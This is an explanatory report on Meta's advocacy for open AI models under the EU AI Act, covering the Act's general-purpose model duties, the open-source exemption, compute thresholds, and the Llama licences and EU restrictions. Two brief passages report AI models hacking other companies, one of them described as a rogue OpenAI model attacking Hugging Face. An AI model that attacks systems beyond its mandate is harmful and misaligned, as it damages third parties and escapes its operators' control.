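# Meta's position on open AI models and the EU AI Act

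## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models, and what it waives for open ones

Since 2023, Meta has presented itself as the defender of "open" AI models in Europe, meaning models that people can download and run themselves. It argues that EU rules put such models at risk. In July 2025, it declined to sign the EU's voluntary code for AI developers (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, 2025).

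The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool that screens job applications. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models used to build such products, and it exempts open models from some of its requirements.

### Which models, and which companies

A general-purpose model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, whatever the licence's conditions. The Act's test is stricter because it requires a free and open-source licence. Whether Meta's licence qualifies is a separate question.

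Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the indicative test in the Commission's published answers on the rules, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Because the test is only indicative, a model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.

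For language models there is a common rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token in training. About two are for making a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four are for working out how to correct the parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. A model with 8 billion parameters is small enough to run on a good desktop computer. Training one on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about seven times the Commission's threshold.

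The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes companies based outside the EU. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, to include offering a model for download, through a cloud service, or inside an app. A company that withholds a model's weights from European developers but builds it into an app for European users has therefore still placed the model on the market.

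People often download open models to change them. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model above, that would mean training on another 5 trillion tokens. A firm that adapts it with 10 billion tokens of its own documents uses less than a thousandth of the original compute and takes on none of a provider's duties. Even a firm that exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it.

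### The duties, and the ones an open model escapes

Article 53 contains most of the basic duties, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives its text as of 27 July 2026. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model and give it to the authorities if they ask. According to the Commission, this documentation covers the model's architecture, training process and data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must also prepare separate information for companies that build products on the model, and supply it without being asked. These companies need to know what the model can and cannot do, partly because they have their own duties under the Act.

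Two further duties concern training data. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for finding and respecting notices from rights holders who opt their works out of text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train the model, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

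Article 54 also requires providers established outside the EU to appoint a representative inside the EU before placing a model on the market. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the representative must check that the documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years and deal with the AI Office. It must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules.

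The open-source exemption, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), removes some of these requirements. A model qualifies if its licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission adds that the release must be "without monetisation".

| Duty | Provision | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
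|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Article 53(1)(a) | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream developers | Article 53(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative (non-EU providers) | Article 54 | No | Yes |
| Testing, risk, incident and security duties | Article 55 | No | Yes |

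The exemption removes some documentation requirements but leaves both duties about training data in place. To qualify, a provider must still publish information about its model's architecture and use. The exemption mainly spares it the rest of the technical file, including the computing and energy figures. The general duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3) has no open-source exception, so the AI Office can still put questions to an exempt provider.

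The exemption is worth having for a small laboratory or a university. But a documentation file and a representative in Europe look like modest expenses for a company with Meta's resources, and the data duties, which the exemption does not waive, are probably more sensitive for it.

### Where the exemption stops

The last column of the table applies to models with systemic risk. The annotated copy of *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes the legal definition of a systemic risk, which is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models.

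The Commission gives two reasons for exempting open models: they support research and innovation, and their openness provides transparency. Neither reason shows that a powerful model is safe. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, trace systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities", as reprinted by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *CHAPTER V*. A licence does not change what a model can do. Publishing the weights lets outsiders study the model and find its faults, but it also makes the model's capabilities available to anyone who wants to misuse them. The drafters resolved this by denying the exemption to any model capable enough to pose systemic risk, whatever its licence.

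"Capable enough" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, and the Act again uses compute as the measure. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the Commission's test for a general-purpose model. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens passes this threshold at roughly 110 billion parameters; one with 400 billion takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The drafters knew that compute is a crude proxy for capability, but a company can calculate it before release. According to the same recital, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better only once it is on the market.

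A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may learn this before training ends. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out about it.

A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, for instance because it is less capable than the most advanced models despite the compute used to train it. The provider bears the burden of proof. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold until the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the argument. Filing a rebuttal does not suspend these duties, so a provider that releases a model while waiting for the decision does so at its own risk.

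The European Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. According to an earlier set of answers from the Commission, the criteria include the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

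Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Raising it would exempt more open models, and lowering it would exempt fewer. The threshold was still 10^25 in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, last updated on 30 July 2026.

Article 55 then adds four duties to those in Articles 53 and 54:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
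- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

These duties fit models that a company hosts itself better than models it releases openly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, change the safeguards and withdraw the model. Once the weights are on thousands of other people's machines, it can do little of that, and it will hear of many incidents only if someone reports them. The Commission describes the security duty as partly a matter of preventing theft, which makes sense before release but means little once anyone may download the weights. A company that releases a model openly therefore has to rely mostly on testing it beforehand. The Act does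 not forbid publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk.

### A different exemption for AI systems

Discussions of open source and the AI Act often treat two largely unrelated exemptions as one. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists four relevant provisions. Two of them, Articles 53(2) and 54(6), are the exemption for models described above. Article 2(12) is about AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The Act "does not apply" to these systems at all unless they are high-risk, involve practices that Article 5 prohibits, or are covered by Article 50, which contains transparency rules such as the labelling of AI-generated content.

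If a volunteer group builds a translation program on a downloaded model and releases it under an open licence, Article 2(12) may exempt the program from the Act. The company that supplied the model must still comply with Chapter V, so Article 2(12) does not put open models outside the law.

The fourth provision, Article 25(4), makes the same distinction. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models.

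### Dates, and what changed in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including any earlier Llama models Meta had released there, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Two texts published in July 2025, shortly before the duties began, help providers comply. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets terms such as "provider" and "open-source licence". They do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, which a provider can sign to show that it meets its duties.

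The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. For general-purpose models, it did not change the duties, the open-source exemption, the 10^25 presumption or any of the three dates.

Only Article 56(6) of Chapter V changed, removing the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The European Parliament and Council explained that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that whoever follows a standard complies with the law. A signatory can rely on the Code as evidence of compliance, while a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

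Two amendments outside Chapter V matter to Meta. One gave the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI built into very large online platforms, a legal category that includes Facebook and Instagram. The other added to Article 5 a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for that purpose and those that lack reasonable safeguards against it. It applies from 2 December 2026, including to open-source systems, because the open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover prohibited practices.

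## The case Meta and Yann LeCun made for open models in Europe

Until the end of 2025, Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and its most outspoken critic of rules for AI models. He shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Innovator reported in November 2023 that both men opposed him in Europe's debate over the AI Act. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, publicly backed the European campaign in 2024, but he talked mostly about growth and red tape, whereas LeCun talked mostly about research and democracy.

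Between them, Meta and LeCun made four claims. The first was that the law should govern what people do with AI, not research and development. The second was that open models stop a few companies from controlling AI and serve Europe's languages and firms. The third was that duties on developers are most burdensome for those who release model weights, because they cannot control what others do with them. The fourth was that Europe's fragmented rules are depriving it of the benefits of open models.

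### Regulating uses, not research

In June 2023, well over a hundred executives and researchers signed an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* (2023), objecting to the draft of the Act that the European Parliament had just adopted. The draft included duties for "foundation models", the usual name at the time for general-purpose models. They complained that it would regulate these models heavily "regardless of their use cases". LeCun signed, giving Meta and New York University as his affiliations, but Zuckerberg did not. The three founders of Mistral AI, a French developer of open models, also signed.

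The signatories wanted the law to set out broad principles and leave the details to an expert body. But they also wanted authorities to enforce "safety testing prior to the introduction of new models". Such testing would apply to the model itself before anyone had used it, so LeCun had signed something milder than the strict principle that only uses of AI should be regulated.

Arthur Mensch, a Mistral founder, stated the principle more sharply that November, in a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced. He argued that governments ban malware but don't regulate the programming language C, even though people can use it to write malware. French President Emmanuel Macron said the same month that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to the Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). A week earlier, Germany,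 France and Italy had halted the negotiations by refusing tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

The comparison with C is weaker than it looks, because a capable model can write malware itself, while a programming language only gives the malware author a notation. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) also pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes the model a product in its own right. According to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, others likened foundation models to the wholesale layer of a telecoms network. On that view, the law should cover the whole production chain and not only what reaches the consumer.

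LeCun's own argument was about research. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in May 2024, the week the EU gave the Act its final approval, he said "the big question" was whether the law should regulate AI research and development at all. CNN's *Big Tech execs say Europe’s new AI law could harm innovation* (2024) quotes him as saying that some clauses of the Act do so, but does not specify which ones.

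On its face, Article 2 of the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, as well as any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Fortune (2023) reported after the December 2023 deal on the Act that Mistral would probably not have to meet the rules for general-purpose AI yet, because it was still in its research and development phase.

LeCun was still partly right. The research exclusion ends when a company places the model on the market, and a free download can count as that. For a laboratory that publishes weights much as academics publish papers, release is part of the research, but it also triggers the Act's duties. Providers of the largest models have duties even earlier, since they must notify the Commission once they know that a training run will pass 10^25 operations. The Act therefore does affect development, but mainly for models near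 the frontier that a company intends to release.

The complaint about research rested on a judgement about danger. LeCun told CNN that working out how to make future superintelligent systems safe was like asking in 1925 how to make jet transport safe, before anyone had invented the jet. The comparison had become much less convincing by the summer of 2026, because AI systems that were not superintelligent were already doing harm. Fortune (2026) noted in August that AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions.

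### Were the rules "added late"?

Negotiators agreed on the Act in early December 2023. LeCun at first welcomed the result because of a Washington Post report, reprinted by Data Center Knowledge, that the deal gave "broad exemptions" to open-source models and could benefit Meta. Within days, though, he complained on social media that the rules for foundation models had been "added late in the text".

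Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called this a flagrant lie in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act* (2023). He wrote that the rules came from the French government and dated from mid-May 2022, six months before ChatGPT.

On 13 May 2022, France held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws, and circulated the Council's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). The text contains duties on risk management, data, documentation and accuracy for any general-purpose system that others might put to a high-risk use. It replaced a Slovenian draft under which putting such a system on the market did not, by itself, make it subject to the Act.

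Marcus was therefore right about the date, by about nineteen months. It is harder to establish a "lie", because the rules did change a great deal at the end. The French text had no compute threshold and tied the duties to possible high-risk uses, which is closer to LeCun's principle than the final law. It expressly covered open-source software. It exempted small and medium-sized firms, and any provider that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses, but publishing a model's weights would not in itself have given Meta any relief. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) describes a compromise from the last days of the talks that had both the 10^25 threshold and a broad exclusion for open-source models, so the late changes that mattered most to Meta were partly in its favour.

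### Keeping AI out of a few hands

LeCun cared most about who would control AI. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that LeCun thought companies backing licences for large training runs wanted to quash competition from open-source models and smaller start-ups. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* collected posts from later that year in which LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that suited them. LeCun warned that if governments regulated open AI, a handful of American and Chinese companies would control the platforms: "This is what keeps me up at night." LeCun did accept regulation of products.

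LeCun later made a fuller argument in a speech at UN Open Source Week 2026, which Belshaw (2026) published as a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun said that people increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and that no assistant is free of bias. If a few companies make all of them, he argued, those companies' languages, values and political leanings will crowd out the rest. In his view, societies need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a variety of newspapers. He said that most countries cannot afford to train a leading model but can adapt one released by others.

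Zuckerberg made the business case with Spotify founder Daniel Ek in an August 2024 essay in The Economist, *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI*. Zuckerberg and Ek (2024) wrote that open models let developers use the latest advances cheaply and give institutions more control over their data. They added that Europe stood to gain more than most because it had more open-source developers than America.

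Meta also stood to gain from open models. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its models to become a kind of operating system for AI, as Android is for phones, with developers building to its standard and Meta earning money from services on top. The Decoder also thought that LeCun, who could have worked anywhere, was stating his personal beliefs and not company strategy. His conduct since leaving Meta supports this, although the company he founded also favours open source. Meta's commercial motive suggests that it would keep its models open only while doing so was profitable, though it does not make the argument for open models wrong.

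A more serious problem is that downloading a model does not give Europe the ability to make one. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, told the EU that Chinese models dominate the open-weight field and that Mistral does not compete at the frontier. A European firm that runs a Chinese or American model on its own servers controls its data but still depends on a foreign developer for the next version.

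LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, which began after he left Meta. Each participant would train a model on its own data, using its own computers, and share only the resulting parameters. The project would combine these into a common model that learns from all the participants' data. LeCun thinks such a model could outperform the proprietary ones. When he spoke at the UN, the project had held its first workshop, in Paris in May 2026, and had a growing list of partners, but it had not yet produced a model that outperformed the proprietary ones.

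The best evidence for the sovereignty argument was the US government's decision in June 2026 to block foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. At VivaTech that month, LeCun compared the move to banning the printing press and added, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). A government can cut off access overnight to a model that runs on an American company's servers, but not to weights already stored on a machine in Lyon.

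### What a developer can control after release

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control over what others do with it. If the law holds developers responsible for what others do with their models, that duty is harder for such a company to meet, and it may decide not to publish. Both the third claim and the strongest objection to it rest on this loss of control.

The French draft of 2022 shows that this was a real possibility. A provider could avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in good faith, but if it learned of significant misuse, it had to take "all necessary measures" to prevent more, which nobody who has released weights could promise. Signatories of the June 2023 letter likewise feared "disproportionate liability risks". The law firm Akin's *Technology Organizations Address Open-Source Development in EU AI Act* (2023) describes how GitHub, Creative Commons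 and others asked lawmakers in July 2023 to do more for open development.

The Centre for Future Generations draws the opposite conclusion. Nobody can recall released weights, users can easily remove the safeguards, and thousands of versions without them are already in circulation. The think tank argues that if developers cannot fix anything after release, that is a reason to ask more of them beforehand. For this reason, it warns against applying arguments from ordinary open-source software to AI models.

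LeCun replied at the UN that people greatly overstate these dangers and that restricting access would be "medieval obscurantism". He again used the printing press as his comparison, which works for a model that passes on knowledge but less well for one that acts. In the same speech, he named coding as one of two areas where current models can invent things, and breaking into computers is largely a coding task.

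Open models can also help defenders. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) recounts how Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used a Chinese open-weight model to fight off an attack by a rogue OpenAI model. The closed models it might have used restrict cybersecurity work. This example counts against the view that every release simply helps attackers, though it does not settle whether open weights help attackers or defenders more.

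The third claim is weak for most open models under the final Act, because the exemption removes several duties and the Act does not hold developers responsible for every later use. It remains strong for models above the systemic-risk threshold, whose providers must manage risks and track incidents under any licence.

### Fragmented rules

By 2024 Meta's main complaint had shifted from the AI Act to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Zuckerberg and Ek did attack "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms", but their example was the GDPR. Regulators had told Meta to delay training on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Zuckerberg and Ek wrote that the regulators had found no breach but could not agree on how the law applied. Meta would therefore withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama from Europe.

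A second open letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* (2024), followed in September 2024. This time Zuckerberg, LeCun and Ek all signed, along with the heads of SAP, Ericsson and others. According to PYMNTS's *Meta, Ericsson Lead Industry Push for Cohesive AI Rules in Europe* (2024), Meta coordinated the letter, which ran as an advertisement in the Financial Times. The signatories warned that Europe would miss out on both open models and multimodal ones, two of Meta's priorities. They asked for "harmonised, consistent, quick and clear decisions" under EU data rules. Neither the essay nor the letter mentions the AI Act by name.

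Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner who has fought Meta for years, agreed with the company that regulation should be more consistent, Meyer (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*. The letter called for clear decisions that would "enable European data to be used in AI training", but regulators could be clear and consistent and still be too strict to allow this.

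The AI Act is a poor example of fragmentation, at least for models, because it is one regulation for the whole EU and the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, defended the Act on roughly these grounds in December 2023. She told the Financial Times, in remarks that Slashdot excerpted, that it would bring "predictability and legal certainty" and so help innovation.

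LeCun also attributed Europe's lag to a lack of investment money. At Davos in January 2025, he said that America has more money to invest because its retirement funds supply it, and that such funds do not exist in Europe, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Meta guru urges Europe to gamble more on AI* (2025). Meta alone planned to invest around $60 billion that year. Clearer privacy decisions would help European start-ups but would not give them comparable budgets.

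### LeCun leaves, and Meta closes its best models

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a short essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. The tone differed markedly from that of his essay with Ek eleven months earlier.

Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025) reported that LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta at the end of the year to found a start-up. His disagreement with Meta was at least as much about science as about openness, since he thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. But he also told the UN audience that he had tried to persuade Meta's leadership to take a big part in a global open model, and that this "didn't quite fly". His statements from 2026 are those of a competitor and critic and do not represent Meta's position.

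Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 as a closed model. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), it would power Meta's apps, and selected partners would get access through a private preview. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break with the Llama models, though Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models.

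The first of these, Muse Glimmer, followed on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters and runs on a computer with a single graphics card. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark. In another essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed" and not belong to a select few (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). He now directed his policy demands at Washington, asking the US to lower barriers for open models so that American companies could compete with Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) saw commercial motives too, since openness would set Meta apart from its rivals and give it a political argument for government support.

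On 12 October, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, but did not release the model's weights. Three days later it released the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited safety and capabilities as reasons and said "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", according to *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026).

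Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin at its release, and estimated that the week's new models had roughly halved the gap with the best Chinese ones. Constantin sees Meta's split between open and closed models as the one the AI Act rewards, but Muse Spark Open may reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations even though it is weaker than Muse Wonder. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. By the usual rule of thumb, it would reach the threshold after about 40 trillion training tokens, a large but plausible amount.

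### Which claims survive

Wang's reasons are hard to reconcile with the first claim. If safety justifies keeping a model's weights private, then a model's capabilities matter before anyone puts it to a particular use. The Act places extra duties on the most capable models for the same reason. LeCun can still argue that the law should regulate only uses, because he thinks the dangers are exaggerated. Meta can still argue that companies, not regulators, should make the judgement, but that is a different argument.

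The claim about concentrated power still holds in part. European companies and public bodies can run Muse Spark Open on their own machines, which matters a good deal after the events of June 2026. For Meta's best model, however, they depend on Meta just as they depend on OpenAI for GPT. Meta has also changed whom it says open models will benefit. Its 2024 letter offered Europe "sovereignty and control", but in October 2026 Wang said that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that these should be American.

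For Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, Meta can still cite the burden on those who release weights. It cannot do so for Muse Wonder, which it can monitor, correct and withdraw like any other hosted product. Only the complaint about fragmented rules still applies in full, because it never depended on openness. To train a model on Europeans' posts, Meta needs the same answers from Europe's privacy regulators whether the model is open or closed.

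## The Llama models withheld from the EU, and whether Meta's licences count as open

In July 2024, a few weeks before Zuckerberg's essay with Ek, Axios reported that Meta would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama, which handles images, audio or video as well as text, from the EU, along with later multimodal models. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The decision did not affect text-only models, and EU developers got the largest of these, Llama 3.1 405B, the same month.

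### The reason Meta gave

Meta's dispute was with privacy regulators. In May 2024, it announced plans to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it said it had sent EU users more than two billion notifications explaining how to opt out. Meta also said it had briefed regulators months before the announcement and received little feedback. In June, it was ordered to pause, and a couple of weeks later privacy regulators across the region sent it dozens of questions. A Meta representative told Axios that the company needed European data for its products to reflect the region's terminology and culture. Meta said Google and OpenAI were already using such data.

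The AI Act is an unlikely reason for Meta to have withheld the models. Llama 3.1 405B was far above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so it was the model the Act would burden most, but Meta released it in the EU. The largest multimodal model Meta withheld that September, in the Llama 3.2 family, had 90 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many.

The GDPR explains more of Meta's decision, but not all of it. If a multimodal model needs European posts to understand European culture, so does a text-only one. Images may carry a greater legal risk because photographs show identifiable people, but Meta did not make that argument in its statement. Meta also planned to launch the new model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical privacy law. It attributed the difference to EU regulators taking much longer to interpret the law.

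Norway is harder to explain, because the GDPR applies there through its membership of the European Economic Area (EEA), but Meta's restriction covers only the EU. Meta could have named the EEA instead, as it did in the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which makes its Irish subsidiary the licensor for anyone in the EEA or Switzerland. The narrower wording may just be loose drafting, or it may mean that Meta was putting pressure on the EU as well as avoiding a legal risk.

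The main obstacle Meta had named disappeared in 2025, but the restriction stayed. Meta announced in April that it would resume training on public posts by adults in the EU, and began in late May after a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop it. Llama 4 had come out in early April with the same clause, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* still explained how the clause worked after the company released Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Meta may not have bothered to revise the terms of models it had replaced, but it could have lifted the restriction by editing one paragraph of a policy, and it left European developers shut out for more than a year.

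Meta has offered a newer multimodal model, Muse Spark, in the EU. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model says that the company placed it on the EU market on 8 April 2026, the day it was launched, and names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the provider. Because the provider is already in the EU, the Act's waiver of the duty to appoint an EU representative doesn't benefit Meta for a model like this one.

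### Whom the restriction excludes

The restriction appears in the acceptable use policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, which are part of the licences. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there do not receive the licence's rights to use, copy, modify or distribute the multimodal models. The policy exempts end users of products that contain the models.

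The same clause, which covers only multimodal models, has affected each release differently. European developers could still use the two small text models in the Llama 3.2 family. Llama 3.3 was text-only, so the clause excluded nobody from using it. Both released Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the clause applies even to a developer who only wants to process text.

A start-up in Berlin that wants to build a tool for reading scanned invoices may not download Llama 4 and adapt it. Running the model on an American server would not help, because the restriction depends on where the company is based. The start-up can use Llama 3.1 or another text-only model, or buy an invoice tool that someone else has built on Llama 4. It can also ask Meta for permission; Meta says it considers requests for prohibited uses case by case.

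Meta says that a US firm may have its EU-based developers work with the multimodal models, since the licence belongs to the company. Those developers may not use the models for personal projects. According to the FAQ, EU-based affiliates may not take part in developing or distributing products with the models. Engineers in Berlin who are employed directly by the US company can therefore do work that engineers employed by its German subsidiary apparently cannot, even if they share an office.

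The US firm may also sell its finished invoice tool in Germany, as part of its normal global distribution, and German customers may use it. This is milder than the original announcement suggested, since Axios had reported that the decision might stop companies outside the EU from offering such products in Europe. But the Berlin start-up still can't use Llama 4 to build a competing tool, which is awkward for Meta because it was promising Europe "sovereignty and control" at the time.

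### Who is responsible for a model inside an imported product

The sale in Germany also raises the question of who must meet the provider's duties under the AI Act when a company supplies a general-purpose model outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product sold inside the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assign those duties to the model's developer, unless the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover building the model into products intended for the EU. If it does, the duties pass to the company that sells the product there.

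Meta's clause probably fails this test. It clearly denies a licence to European developers, but it expressly protects end users in the EU, and the FAQ allows American firms to sell to them, so Meta has not excluded the European market. This is an inference from the wording, and the Commission has published no decision on the point. If the inference is right, Meta remains the provider of the Llama 4 model inside the invoice tool, and the US firm is responsible only for the tool.

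The opposite reading would burden Meta's customers. The US firm would have to publish a summary of the training content for a model it did not train, and only Meta has most of that information. A company that wanted to shift the duties would have to forbid its licensees to sell in the EU, which would shut them out of a large market and make the model less attractive.

### Meta's licences under the Commission's guidelines

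The open-source exemption depends on what a licence allows, whatever the company calls it. Under the guidelines, access, use, modification and distribution are separate rights, and the exemption does not apply if any of them is missing. Four parts of the Llama terms are relevant to this test.

**The limit on users.** A company needs separate permission from Meta if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. Meta can refuse at its "sole discretion". The Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 4 licences all have this limit. The limit depends only on user numbers in the month before release, so a start-up that later grows past 700 million users keeps its rights. The limit affects a handful of companies, most of them Meta's competitors.

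The European Commission's guidelines contain no exception for limits that affect few companies. Among the restrictions that disqualify a licence, they list a requirement for additional licensing "if monthly active users exceed a certain number", which closely matches Meta's clause. The guidelines also treat payment for use over a certain scale as monetisation, which rules out the exemption too. The Llama 3.2 licence mentions no price for the extra permission, so the rule on additional licensing is the safer basis for objecting to it.

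**The EU restriction.** Under the guidelines, anyone interested must be able to obtain the model freely. A provider may take reasonable security measures, such as verifying users, but may not use them to discriminate unfairly, "for example on the basis of their country of origin". Meta's clause isn't a security measure, and it restricts people by where they live or do business, which isn't quite the same as origin. The clause still conflicts with the guidelines, which require all four rights, because a developer in Berlin has none of them for Llama 4.

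The purpose of the exemption supports the same conclusion. The Act's recitals justify it partly by the "growth opportunities" that open models offer the EU economy, and that reason hardly applies to a licence that excludes every company based in the EU.

Meta's bans on certain uses are easier to defend. The guidelines say a licence must generally allow use for any purpose, but they accept reasonable bans on uses that seriously endanger public safety, security or people's fundamental rights. Each ban must be proportionate to the danger and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Meta's bans on using Llama 4 for terrorism, child exploitation and illegal weapons should easily meet these conditions.

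Other bans are much broader. The policy prohibits using Llama 4 to operate critical infrastructure, transport technologies or heavy machinery, however small the risk. Meta's FAQ says that an electric company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, although a registered infrastructure operator may use it for unrelated work. The policy also forbids spam and presenting the model's output as written by a human, which rarely threaten public safety.

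Meta's ban on circumventing safety measures, or enabling functions it has disabled, conflicts with the right to modify the model. A researcher who removes the safeguards to study how robust they are is modifying the model, which the guidelines say anyone must be free to do. Meta could answer that this ban is itself a safety restriction. Its offer to consider prohibited uses case by case is harder to reconcile with "objective, non-discriminatory criteria".

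A product built on Llama must display "Built with Llama", which looks like the attribution that the guidelines permit. The naming rule in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* goes further. Anyone who uses the model's outputs to train another AI model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name, even if it contains none of Meta's weights. This is still an improvement on the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences, which prohibited using the models' outputs to train other models at all.

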